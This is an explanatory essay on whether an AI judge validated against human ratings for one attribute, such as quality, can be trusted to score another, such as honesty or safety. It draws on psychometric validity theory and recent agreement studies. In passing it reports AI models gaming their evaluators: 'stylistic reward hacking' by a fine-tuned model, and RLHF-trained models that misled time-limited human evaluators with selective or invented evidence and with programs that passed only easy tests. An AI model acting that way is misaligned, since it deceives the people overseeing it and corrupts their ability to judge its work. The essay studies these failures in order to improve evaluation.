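# Whether an AI judge validated for one attribute can be trusted for another

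## AI judges, the attributes they score, and what validity means

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use judges because human raters are slow and expensive, while a model can grade thousands of answers in an afternoon. Each score is meant to measure some attribute of an answer, such as its quality, honesty or safety. Before relying on a judge, developers usually compare its scores with human ratings of one attribute, most often overall quality, which becomes the judge's validated attribute. Later users often treat the same judge's scores as evidence about a new attribute, for which nobody has made that comparison. Whether this is justified depends partly on how language models behave and partly on what justifies saying that a number measures one thing and not another, a question psychologists took up in the 1950s.

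### What goes into a judge and what comes out

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) gives a general description that fits most AI judges. The judge receives an item, usually a user's prompt and a model's answer, along with a rubric, the written instructions that tell a judge or a human rater what to score and how. Sometimes it also receives a reference answer to compare against. It may look at one answer, two side by side, or a longer list. It returns a score, a choice, a ranking or a label such as "harmful", plus an explanation and suggestions for improvement if the prompt asks for them.

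*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical pipeline, used by the benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto. The judge, a version of GPT-4, reads a question and writes its own answer. It then compares a candidate model's answer with a fixed baseline model's and gives a preference on a five-point scale. Each comparison runs twice, once in each order, to cancel the judge's tendency to favour an answer for its position. The 500 questions yield 1,000 judgments per candidate, which a statistical model condenses into a single win rate over the baseline.

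That judge is a prompted one: a general-purpose model that gets its task from the rubric at the moment of use. A reward model, by contrast, is a judge that developers have trained for the purpose. They show it many pairs of answers with a record of which answer people preferred, and adjust it until its scores reproduce those choices. The usual training objective rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability of winning:

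P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of one point gives the leader about 73 per cent. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction, and a reward of 4 means nothing by itself. The training data record which answer won but not why, and the reward model learns whatever mixture of accuracy, tone, length and layout best predicts winning.

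A reward model's training labels fix the attribute it scores, whereas the attribute a prompted judge is supposed to score is described in a paragraph of text that anyone can rewrite in a minute. Some developers blur this distinction by training judges that also accept a rubric. Collecting new human ratings to check a judge after its prompt is rewritten takes much more work than the rewriting, and people skip it.

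### One question, four answers

Suppose four AI models answer a question from a person who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and wants to know whether ibuprofen is safe to take for a sore back. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding, so the person should avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor advises otherwise.

| Answer | What it tells the person | Quality | Honesty | Safety |
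|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished and true | A clear, well-organised warning, with the reason for it | 1st | joint 1st | joint 2nd |
| Polished and false | An equally clear and friendly assurance that normal doses are fine | 2nd | 4th | 4th |
| Plain and true | "No, that can make you bleed. Ask your pharmacist." | 3rd | joint 1st | joint 2nd |
| Refusal | "I can't give medical advice. Please see a doctor." | 4th | 3rd | 1st |

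The case is invented, and the rankings depend on how each attribute is defined. Quality is what a lay reader would prefer without looking anything up. Honesty means telling the person what is true and asserting nothing false. The refusal asserts nothing false but tells the person little. Safety is scored on a cautious rubric that rates a bare referral to a doctor as least risky.

Four answers make six pairs. In five of them, one answer is more honest than the other, and the quality ranking picks the more honest answer in three of those five. It picks the safer answer in only one pair. Both of its failures on honesty involve the polished falsehood, so a set of test answers without confident falsehoods would make a quality judge look like a good honesty judge.

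The refusal's rank also depends on how the rubric defines safety. If the rubric counted a withheld warning as harm, the refusal would drop from first place to third, even though the answers hadn't changed. Two people who want to measure "safety" may therefore need different judges if they define it differently.

### Three ways to reuse a judge

The simplest way to reuse a judge's score is to report it as a measure of a different attribute. Feuer and colleagues documented this in research on preference optimisation, which trains a model towards answers people prefer. Researchers tested their methods solely or mainly on benchmarks in which an AI judge picks the preferred answer, then wrote in their abstracts that the methods reduced harm, improved reasoning or made responses more accurate. Some of those claims may have been true, but a win rate measures only how often the judge preferred a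 model's answers. In the warfarin case, the model with the polished falsehood would beat both the blunt, correct model and the one that declined.

This kind of relabelling is easy to spot because anyone can compare the result's name with the rubric. A problem is harder to see when the rubric does name the new attribute, but users trust the judge because the same model did well under an earlier rubric. For example, earlier work had shown that Arena-Hard-Auto's verdicts correlate strongly with human preferences. To expose the judge's biases, Feuer and colleagues rewrote its template so that it stated separate preferences on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness as well as an overall preference. A developer might report the resulting safety preferences as a safety result because this judge agrees with people, but that agreement was measured under a different instruction.

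Rubrics also change while the attribute's name stays the same. The human raters of SummEval, a standard collection of machine-written summaries, scored fluency from 1 to 5 with five summaries in front of them at once, and their instructions defined fluency as the grammar and writing of individual sentences. Chehbouni and colleagues examined how three later papers asked AI judges to score fluency. One team wrote its own definition and used a scale from 1 to 3. Another kept the original definition, added a muddled reference to "disfluency", and tried a scale up to 100. The third gave no definition. This is a milder fault than an unchecked safety column, since such studies do compare the judge with the human ratings. But the judge and the humans were answering different questions, so a correlation between their scores is hard to interpret.

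The remaining kind of reuse treats a score as a target, which people select or train with to get something else. A well-documented example comes from American health care. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses software that chose patients for programmes offering extra support to people with complex illnesses. The programmes were for patients with the greatest care needs, but needs are hard to observe, so the software predicted care costs instead. Costs reflect access to care as well as health, and Black patients had incurred very different costs from white patients with the same needs. Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such system and found that only 18 per cent of the patients it selected were Black. Black and white patients with comparable predicted costs were not comparably healthy, and more accurate cost predictions would not have fixed this.

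Training a language model on preferences in the hope of making it accurate and harmless has the same structure. Feuer and colleagues describe a small fine-tuned model that the Arena-Hard judge ranked above GPT-4. Its answers were verbose, didactic and blandly polite whatever the prompt, which they call "stylistic reward hacking". Selecting answers by score makes a mismatch worse than only reporting the scores does, because selection favors whatever raises the score. If the pool lacks the polished true answer about warfarin, a system that keeps the answer scored highest for quality keeps the false one.

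### Construct validity

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what evidence a publisher should gather before releasing a psychological test. Its chief innovation was construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Testers could already defend a test by correlating it with a criterion, an outside measure of the thing they cared about. For example, an employer who doesn't care whether applicants can manipulate blocks may still use a block test because it may predict how well they work. Testers could also define a universe of content and show that the test sampled it fairly. Neither method suits an attribute such as anxiety, for which no single outside measure or list of contents is fully adequate. Cronbach and Meehl called such an attribute a construct, which testers can't observe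 directly and instead infer from scores.

The quality and honesty of a chatbot's answers are also constructs. Correctness on a question with a known answer is closer to an ordinary criterion, which is one reason researchers so often test correctness in place of honesty.

Their leading example translates easily to AI judges. Suppose a test X correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. Anyone who only wants to predict sweating needs just that coefficient and a description of the experiment. But if the tester says that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone could reply that it measures academic ambition, and that ambitious students sweat when they fail. The coefficient fits both explanations, so choosing between them takes further findings. The ambition explanation becomes less plausible if X also correlates .45 with fraternity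 brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims.

An AI judge whose scores correlate .80 with human preference is useful for predicting preference. If a developer claims that the scores show honesty, the correlation is equally compatible with that claim and with the rival explanation that the scores reflect polish instead.

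Spiker and McCandless proposed that a new test which predicts scores on a well-established test could rely on the evidence for the established test, a shortcut that resembles current practice with AI judges. Cronbach and Meehl allowed this only if the two tests correlate so highly that neither has any appreciable reliable variance of its own. A correlation of .80 falls well short of that standard, because it leaves 36 per cent of the variance unshared (1 − .80² = .36). Some of that will be noise, but the unshared variance is easily large enough to include a consistent preference for style over truth.

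They also treated validity as a matter of degree, to be stated as definitely as possible, rather than as a pass mark. Their example, which gives rough bounds, defines creativity as independent of knowledge. If a supposed creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 16 per cent of its reliable variance (.40²) has nothing to do with creativity. If it correlates .60 with a somewhat relevant laboratory task, then tentatively at least 36 per cent (.60²) reflects creativity. The share that reflects creativity is therefore between 36 and 84 per cent. That interval is wide, and for most AI judges on most new attributes, nobody has the figures to calculate even a range like this.

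People have to agree on what a construct means before they can agree on whether a judge measures it. Cronbach and Meehl imagined one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" for overt assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness would convince the first that it does not. The two safety rubrics that conflict over the refusal likewise define safety differently, and more data about the judge will not reconcile them.

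#### Validity belongs to a reading of the score

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service held that validity is a property of the meaning of a test's scores, not of the test itself. The same scores can support one interpretation well and another badly. People still speak of "a validated judge" as though validity were a property of the model.

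Messick named two ways an interpretation of scores can fail. In construct underrepresentation, the assessment is too narrow and misses part of the attribute, as an honesty rubric would if it checked facts but ignored misleading omissions. In construct-irrelevant variance, something outside the attribute affects the scores. What counts as outside depends on what the scores are claimed to measure. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a measure of mathematical knowledge but belongs to the broader "mathematical power" that American teaching standards describe. Similarly, when an AI judge scores a response, polish is a legitimate part of quality but contaminates a measure of honesty. If a quality score is relabeled "honesty", the numbers stay the same, but the part that correctly reflected polish becomes error.

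The professional bodies came to hold much the same position. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes the definition in the joint *Standards* of the American educational and psychological associations, which ties validity to the support for "interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests". The California State Personnel Board's selection manual reproduces a passage from the *Standards* that makes it "incumbent on the user to justify the new use", with new evidence if necessary. Applied to AI judges, this puts the burden of justification on the team that reads a preference score as a safety score, not on whoever built the judge.

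Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that interpretation and use are incompatible concerns, and that combining them under the word "validity" has held the field back. His separation fits reward models rather well, since a reward model can be a sound measure of what people prefer but a poor training target if the aim is honesty. Anyone who wants to reuse a judge needs evidence under either view, so the dispute changes little in practice.

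Michael Kane thought that the literature explained well how to collect each type of validity evidence but said very little about which type to collect, so testers gathered whatever was convenient. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed that they first write out the interpretive argument, the chain of inferences from the score to the conclusion, and then spend their effort on its most doubtful link. For a relabelled win rate, the argument might be that the judge prefers this model's answers, that people would prefer them too, that answers people prefer contain fewer falsehoods, and that the model is therefore more honest. Studies of agreement between judges and people support the step from the judge's preferences to people's. They don't test the step from preference to truth, and the warfarin answers show how that step can fail.

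#### Reliability is a different matter

Jacobs and Wallach brought this vocabulary to machine learning, arguing that computer scientists tend to confuse a construct with the procedure they use to measure it. They distinguish reliability from construct validity. A measure is reliable if similar inputs, perhaps at different times, give similar outputs. It has construct validity if the evidence supports reading those outputs as a measure of the stated construct. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave a New York teacher with 26 years' experience a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. No teacher changes that much in a year, so we can tell the scores were unreliable without a theory of good teaching.

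A judge can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing, which is harder to notice than unreliability of that kind. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They compared edits that changed only a claim's wording with edits that human annotators agreed had changed how far it overreached. They set the cut-off for a changed verdict so that judges stayed steady under harmless rewording. At that cut-off, verdicts held on 94.5 per cent of the harmless edits, but changed on only 31.9 per cent of the edits that should have changed them. A looser cut-off would raise the second figure and lower the first. The experiment covers only one attribute, but it shows that a judge can be highly consistent while responding poorly to the attribute it is meant to score.

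Two kinds of evidence bear on validity directly. Convergent validity is evidence that two different measures of the same attribute agree. Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different attributes can be told apart, so that they correlate only as far as the attributes themselves do. Both terms go back to Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, who insisted on having both and pointed out that a test can fail because it correlates too highly with a test of something else. (Their matrix is a table of correlations among several attributes, each measured by several methods.)

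Campbell and Fiske also put reliability and validity on a single scale. Agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing shows reliability when the methods are as similar as possible, and validity when they are as different as possible. Running the same AI judge twice is at the reliability end of this scale. Using a second language model with the same rubric is only slightly closer to the validity end, since the two models may share training data and favor the same kinds of answers. Checking the judge against questions with known answers is much closer to the validity end.

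Where human ratings fall on that scale depends on the attribute and the raters. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure creates a false sense of security. In their example, software that predicts reoffending from arrest records would agree well with other software built on arrest records, but both would miss crimes that led to no arrest. An honesty judge's agreement with lay raters can mislead in the same way if those raters cannot tell the true warfarin answer from the false one. Disagreement with people does not always count against a judge. Cronbach and Meehl recalled that people first trusted the thermometer because it matched the human sense of heat. It later displaced that sense because its readings were more regular and physicists had a theory that explained them. An AI judge might likewise displace human ratings, but that would require independent evidence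 of that kind, beyond a record of disagreement.

Chehbouni and colleagues report that most early studies of AI judges relied mainly on convergent validity. These studies established it by correlating the judge's scores with human ratings from existing benchmarks.

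## Agreement with human ratings

Most validation studies of AI judges follow the same steps, and the agreement figure they report depends on the researchers' choices at each step. Anyone who wants to reuse a judge for a new attribute needs to know those choices as well as the figure.

### How a validation study works

Researchers first sample items, usually prompts with either one answer or two answers to compare. The sample limits which mistakes the study can reveal, as the polished falsehood about warfarin showed.

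Researchers then collect human ratings, preferably several for each item, since a single rating doesn't show whether an odd score came from a hard item or a careless rater. The raters may be crowdworkers, specialists or ordinary chatbot users. They may have three minutes per item or no time limit, and may work with or without a correct answer to check against.

Researchers combine the human ratings into one label per item, by majority vote or by averaging, and often call the result a gold label. This removes some noise, but a majority vote gives an item on which five raters split three to two the same label as an item on which all five agreed.

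The judge then rates the same items, and the researchers calculate how well its verdicts match the human labels. The simplest measure is raw agreement:

p_o = (items on which the judge and the human label match) / (all items)

Some matches would happen by luck even if the judge never read the answers. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

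Here p_e is the agreement that chance alone would produce. It is the sum, across all labels, of the share of items to which the judge gives that label multiplied by the share to which the humans give it. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The basic formula counts small and large disagreements on a five-point scale equally, so for ordered scores researchers often use a weighted version that gives partial credit for near misses.

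Many studies instead report a correlation, which is high if the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones. It ignores any constant difference between the two sets of scores and any stretching or squeezing of the scale. If people give three answers 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gives them 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is a perfect 1.0 although the two never agree. This does no harm if a developer only wants to rank models, but a developer who blocks every answer that the judge scores below 3 would block two that people found acceptable. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that scores answers 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with human scores is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45.

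Finally, the researchers compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. A kappa of 0.60 for the judge is excellent if two humans reach 0.62 but poor if they reach 0.90. A judge can exceed the human figure, which researchers often treat as a ceiling, without being more accurate than the raters. The quirks of both raters lower their agreement with each other, while only one rater's quirks lower that rater's agreement with a judge that follows average opinion. Both figures also have to be calculated the same way. Scoring the judge against a majority label, but the humans against each other one at a time, makes the judge look better by comparison.

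The result applies to the judge with the prompt used in the study. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) made trivial changes to judges' prompts, adding typos and line breaks or substituting synonyms. They then fitted a statistical model from educational testing that separates the quality of the items from the behaviour of the scorer. By their measure, GPT-4o's scoring of summaries stayed stable for relevance, consistency and fluency, but not for coherence. They also argue that agreement with people shows only that the two sets of results are similar and does not settle whether the judge is reliable.

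### When the attribute is rare

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 answers and experts find 50 of them unsafe. An AI judge flags 30 answers, of which 10 are truly unsafe.

| | Experts: unsafe | Experts: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Judge: safe | 40 | 930 | 970 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The judge and the experts agree on 940 answers, or 94 per cent. The judge calls 3 per cent of answers unsafe and the experts call 5 per cent unsafe, so chance agreement is already very high:

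p_e = (0.03 × 0.05) + (0.97 × 0.95) = 0.923

κ = (0.940 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) ≈ 0.22

The judge misses 40 of the 50 unsafe answers, and two thirds of its flags are false alarms. A judge that called every answer safe would reach 95 per cent agreement.

Suppose the developer trusted this judge because it had also agreed with people 94 per cent of the time on quality, in a test set where half the answers were bad. With 500 bad answers and only 60 errors in total, the judge must have caught at least 440 of the bad answers, or 88 per cent, even if every error was a missed bad answer. But with only 50 unsafe answers, the same 60 errors could include all of them. Agreement of 94 per cent therefore guarantees that the judge is useful for the balanced attribute, but not that it can find any cases of the rare one.

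| Invented case | Agreement | Kappa | Bad or unsafe answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, half the answers bad, 6% errors on good and bad alike | 94% | 0.88 | 94% |
| Safety, 5% unsafe, 6% errors on safe and unsafe alike | 94% | 0.58 | 94% |
| Safety, 5% unsafe, the judge described above | 94% | 0.22 | 20% |
| Safety, 5% unsafe, a judge that calls everything safe | 95% | 0 | 0% |

In the best case, the judge's 6 per cent error rates on quality would carry over unchanged to safety. It would then catch 47 of the 50 unsafe answers, but it would also flag 57 safe ones, so more than half its flags would be wrong. Its kappa would be 0.58 for safety, compared with 0.88 for quality, despite the same error rates. Kappa depends on how common the attribute is, so a developer can't compare kappas for two attributes without knowing how common each one was in its test set.

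For a rare attribute, it's more informative to report the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches and the share of its flags that are right. Estimating the first share takes a fair number of unsafe answers, but a random sample of 200 would contain only about ten.

### Agreement figures for real judges

The best-known agreement figure dates from 2023, when Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with follow-ups for testing chatbots. They reported that GPT-4, as a judge, agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The figure still influences what people expect of AI judges, though newer models have overtaken GPT-4. It measures agreement about which answer people preferred, and the comparison did not check whether that answer was true or safe.

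In October 2025 Han and colleagues published results on a narrower task. Three trained annotators scored 1,994 answers to questions from six datasets, comparing each with a reference answer. An answer earned 1 if it fully answered the question, 0.5 if it did so partly, and 0 if it failed or contradicted the facts. The average kappa between two annotators was 0.801. Fifty-four language models then scored the same answers. Thirty-six of them correlated with the annotators' average score at 0.80 or higher, but only 27 of those also agreed with the individual annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, or better.

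The stricter test, whether a judge's kappa falls within one standard deviation of the human average, is rough because three annotators provide only three pairs from which to estimate that spread. Four judges agreed with the annotators more than the annotators typically agreed with one another. Han and colleagues call these judges "super-consistent" and leave open whether they are more reliable or simply miss subtleties. The task also makes judging easier, because the judge is given the correct answer and only has to check whether another text means the same thing.

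The largest recent comparison is less favourable to judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench with expert human preferences, 350 items from JudgeBench with labels for objective correctness, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. On MT-Bench, every judge matched the human choice 79 to 85 per cent of the time. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were much lower, from 0.38 to 0.51.

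Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but by their formula, chance would produce a much smaller gap. MT-Bench has three labels: the first answer wins, the second wins, or they tie. If the labels are balanced, as Norman and colleagues say, chance agreement is about one third, and 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. A more likely explanation is that the percentages exclude comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappas include them. If so, a kappa of 0.48 would correspond to agreement on about 65 per cent of all comparisons. In any case, the familiar figure of 80-odd per cent covers only the comparisons in which people preferred one answer.

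The same judges' kappas varied much more on JudgeBench, from 0.27 to 0.88. Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where its verdicts matched the correct label about 66 per cent of the time. A developer who chose it to check correctness because it agreed with human preferences would have chosen poorly. JudgeBench is also harder than MT-Bench, so the drop reflects difficulty as well as the change of attribute.

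Several judges appear in both studies. The kappas of four of them show how much the choice of test matters:

| Judge | *Judge's Verdict*: match with a reference answer | MT-Bench: human preference | JudgeBench: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.813 | 0.392 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.792 | 0.451 | 0.487 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.786 | 0.465 | 0.283 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.768 | 0.440 | 0.633 |

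The columns use different labels in different proportions, so only the order within each column is informative. Mixtral 8x22B ranked first on Han and colleagues' list of the best judges but last of 21 on JudgeBench. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of these four when given a reference answer and easily the best on JudgeBench. Han and colleagues' test and JudgeBench could both be described as testing whether a judge can recognise a correct answer. But comparing an answer with a reference seems to take a different skill from working out which of two answers is right, and validation on one of these tasks doesn't transfer to the other.

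Norman and colleagues used a single prompt template and switched off the extended reasoning that some of the newer models offer, so those models might do better in ordinary use. One judge in their study, the small open model Qwen 3 8B, was consistent for a bad reason. It repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but it favoured one position. When it saw every pair in both orders, that position won about 69 per cent of the time, whereas a judge that ignored position would have chosen each one 50 per cent of the time.

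### How far to trust the human labels

Most of these figures rest on the assumption that the human label is correct. That assumption fails most clearly when an item has more than one reasonable rating. A sarcastic comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another, but a rater who sees both must still choose one label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects the choice of judge.

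In a hypothetical set of 100 comments, 10 are clearly toxic, 60 are clearly harmless, and 30 could reasonably be called either. Raters who have to choose one label call all 30 doubtful comments harmless. Judge A flags the 10 toxic comments and the 30 doubtful ones, so it agrees with the raters on 70 comments. Judge B flags nothing and agrees with them on 90. A developer who goes by agreement picks Judge B, which is useless because it misses every toxic comment. If the raters could have marked the doubtful comments as both toxic and harmless, the developer would have seen that Judge A gave a reasonable verdict on all 100 comments and Judge B on only 90.

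In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, the same researchers describe this with a simple model:

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the distribution of the sets of options that raters would endorse if they considered the item carefully. E describes their slips of attention, and F describes how they choose one option when they find several reasonable. O is the distribution of single labels that researchers see. Different combinations of θ and F can produce the same O, so researchers can't recover what raters found reasonable from single labels alone. A judge may also decide doubtful cases differently from people, and researchers who measure agreement then count the difference as error.

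Guerdan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a judge from 9 commercial language models, using 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, the judge that best agreed with forced single labels performed 31 per cent worse than the judge they chose by asking raters for every reasonable option. (An earlier version of the paper, which tested only toxicity ratings, reported 34 per cent.) More than one rating is often reasonable for the attributes for which people most want to reuse a judge, since raters can disagree in good faith about what counts as harmful or misleading.

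#### Ratings that follow tone

Even when an item has one correct rating, raters may not give it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark whether answers contained any of ten kinds of error, while a separate group rated the overall quality of the same answers from 1 to 5. They estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misreadings of the prompt lowered it much less. Even if a judge reproduced these quality scores perfectly, its scores would therefore be a weak measure of factual accuracy.

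Hosking and colleagues found that an answer's tone biases crowdworkers even when they are asked directly about factual errors. The researchers had language models write answers in an assertive or cautious tone and gave these to crowdworkers without revealing the instruction. They also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own check found fewer.

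Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the check is not independent, because the people who expected this result also produced the reference ratings. The models also date from 2023. But the experiment is stronger evidence than the .68 correlation they found between assertiveness and overall quality, because it varied tone directly. The correlation could arise because better answers sound more assertive. The experiment implies that an honesty judge misled by confident prose, as the crowd was, will agree with the crowd's ratings more than a judge that is not misled.

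Training on human ratings can make these errors more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score highly on a reward that stands in for human approval. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. Another model wrote programs, which evaluators had ten minutes to judge and could check with their own tests. The researchers already knew which answers and programs were correct.

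After training, human approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators also became less accurate. In the question task, when the reward model was trained on evaluations of that task, their error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent. Each question had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have produced an error rate of about 50 per cent. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. In their feedback, evaluators described answers backed by selective or invented evidence, and programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed on other inputs.

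Wen and colleagues had too few human evaluations to train a reward model for the programming task. They saw that evaluators mostly ran a couple of simple tests, so as a substitute for human approval they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. Passing those tests correlated .59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the .63 correlation between one evaluator and another, while true correctness correlated only .49. By the usual standard of agreement with people, a judge that ran only two easy tests would therefore look almost as good as a human and better than a judge that was always right.

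The models had only about seven billion parameters and the evaluators worked under time limits, so the percentages don't measure how often users of today's systems approve wrong answers. They still illustrate Jacobs and Wallach's warning about agreement with a flawed measure.

#### Labels that surface features can predict

A judge may also agree with human labels for reasons unrelated to the attribute. Chen and colleagues, who ran the August 2026 experiment with edited scientific claims, tested how easily this could happen on five public sets of labels. They trained simple predictors using only surface features of an answer, such as its length, punctuation, formatting, character patterns and number of hedging words. Four of the sets contain pairs of answers, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The predictors picked the labelled winner in 54.7 per cent of pairs in RM-Bench,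 62.4 per cent in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4 per cent in MT-Bench, where the labels are human votes. They did little better than chance on the fifth set, HelpSteer2, which rates answers one at a time.

Chen and colleagues propose that developers report what they call validation power:

validation power = (agreement between humans) − (agreement reached by the best surface-only predictor)

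If people agree with each other on about 80 per cent of MT-Bench comparisons, a judge has roughly 13 points above the surface-feature baseline in which to show that it responds to anything else. Measuring from 50 per cent instead would make that range seem to be 30 points.

Attempts to remove cues such as length can introduce new ones. RewardBench required the correct answer to be no longer than the wrong one, so that judges could not succeed by favouring long answers. As a result, a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right in 59.7 per cent of pairs. RM-Bench did better by varying the style of both correct and incorrect answers.

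The audit shows that a judge could get part of its agreement with human ratings from surface features, but not that real judges do. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdicts on MT-Bench for any of their 21 judges, though they tried only one prompt. This is evidence against length as the main surface feature behind the agreement, but they didn't test the others. The predictors also seem to learn patterns specific to each set. Only two of the twenty possible transfers from one set to another could be tested, because the sets use different labels, and in both the predictors did much worse than on the set they were trained on.

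#### Attributes that human opinion defines

The MT-Bench result may arise because people like longer or better-formatted answers, a possibility Chen and colleagues say they can't rule out. If so, the votes record people's preferences accurately, and a judge that learns to favour such answers is measuring preference correctly.

The best defence of human ratings as a reference is that some attributes consist of what people think. Whether readers find an answer pleasant or a joke offensive is a matter of their opinion, so there is nothing better than human ratings to check a judge against. Hosking and colleagues themselves conclude that human evaluation is necessary despite its faults. For such attributes, the work on ambiguous ratings is more a case for recording raters' opinions more fully, including their doubts and disagreements, than a criticism of the raters.

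The defence depends on asking the right people. A comment can be offensive in one culture and harmless in another, and a judge that agrees with raters from one group may not agree with raters from the other. The defence also covers fewer attributes than people tend to assume. Even a preference can rest on a factual mistake. Someone who prefers a polished answer saying that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin would presumably change their mind on learning that this is false. Truth and correctness don't depend on opinion, so human ratings of them are useful only as far as the raters can find out the answer. Giving raters time and sources helps. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' question task also came from people, but those people had no time limit.

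Safety judgments involve both opinion and fact. Raters can legitimately decide whether a refusal that withholds a warning counts as harmful, but their votes don't determine whether two drugs cause bleeding when taken together. A single agreement figure for a safety judge combines both kinds of question, so a judge could score high by sharing the raters' view of refusals and their mistakes about drugs.

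## Agreement measured separately for each attribute

The most direct evidence of how well a judge will apply a new rubric comes from studies that compare judges with people on several attributes and report each attribute separately. Five recent studies do this for sixteen attributes in all. Agreement between judges and people ranges from none to about as high as agreement between experts.

*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) had three inexpensive models judge 24 AI-written explanations of why a program had failed. Twelve people with a software engineering background marked the same explanations pass or fail on four criteria: identifying the problem, setting out the causes clearly, suggesting usable next steps, and being brief. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) used harder material and stronger judges.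 GPT-5.4 analysed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and three senior law students and three AI judges scored its analyses. They recorded whether each of four standard legal steps was present, how comprehensive it was compared with the Court's own reasoning, and how concise the whole analysis was. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) compared five older models' marks for 67 Italian psychology essays with those of two expert raters.

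In the other two studies, researchers had built a benchmark and needed to check its judges. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can find formulas that explain scientific data. Its judges score whether a formula is scientifically valid, whether it has the same structure as a hidden law, and whether a formula written from memory matches a published one. Five experts independently scored 135 items for each attribute. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores ten-turn conversations on two attributes. One is sycophancy, which includes giving in to the user without good reason and offering unearned praise. The other is whether the model acknowledges the user's feelings accurately and respects their choices.

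| Study | Attribute | Judges with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porbeck and colleagues | Identifies the problem | 86% match | Unanimous on 42% of items |
| | Clear causes | 74% match | Unanimous on 17% |
| | Usable next steps | 88% match | Unanimous on 38% |
| | Brevity | 58% match | Unanimous on 0% |
| Raina and colleagues | Legal step present | 96 to 98% match | 97% match |
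| | Comprehensiveness | Correlation 0.16 to 0.33 | Alpha 0.09 |
| | Conciseness | Correlation 0.23 to 0.28 | Alpha 0.11 |
| Gaggioli and colleagues | Coherence | Correlation −0.12 to 0.01 | Unknown |
| | Originality | Correlation 0.08 to 0.27 | Unknown |
| | Relevance | Correlation −0.08 and 0.01 (two judges) | Unknown |
| | Feasibility | Correlation −0.07 to 0.17 (four judges) | Unknown |
| Huang and colleagues | Scientific validity | Kappa 0.82 | Kappa 0.82 to 0.91 |
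| | Structure | Weighted kappa 0.84 | Weighted kappa 0.74 to 0.90 |
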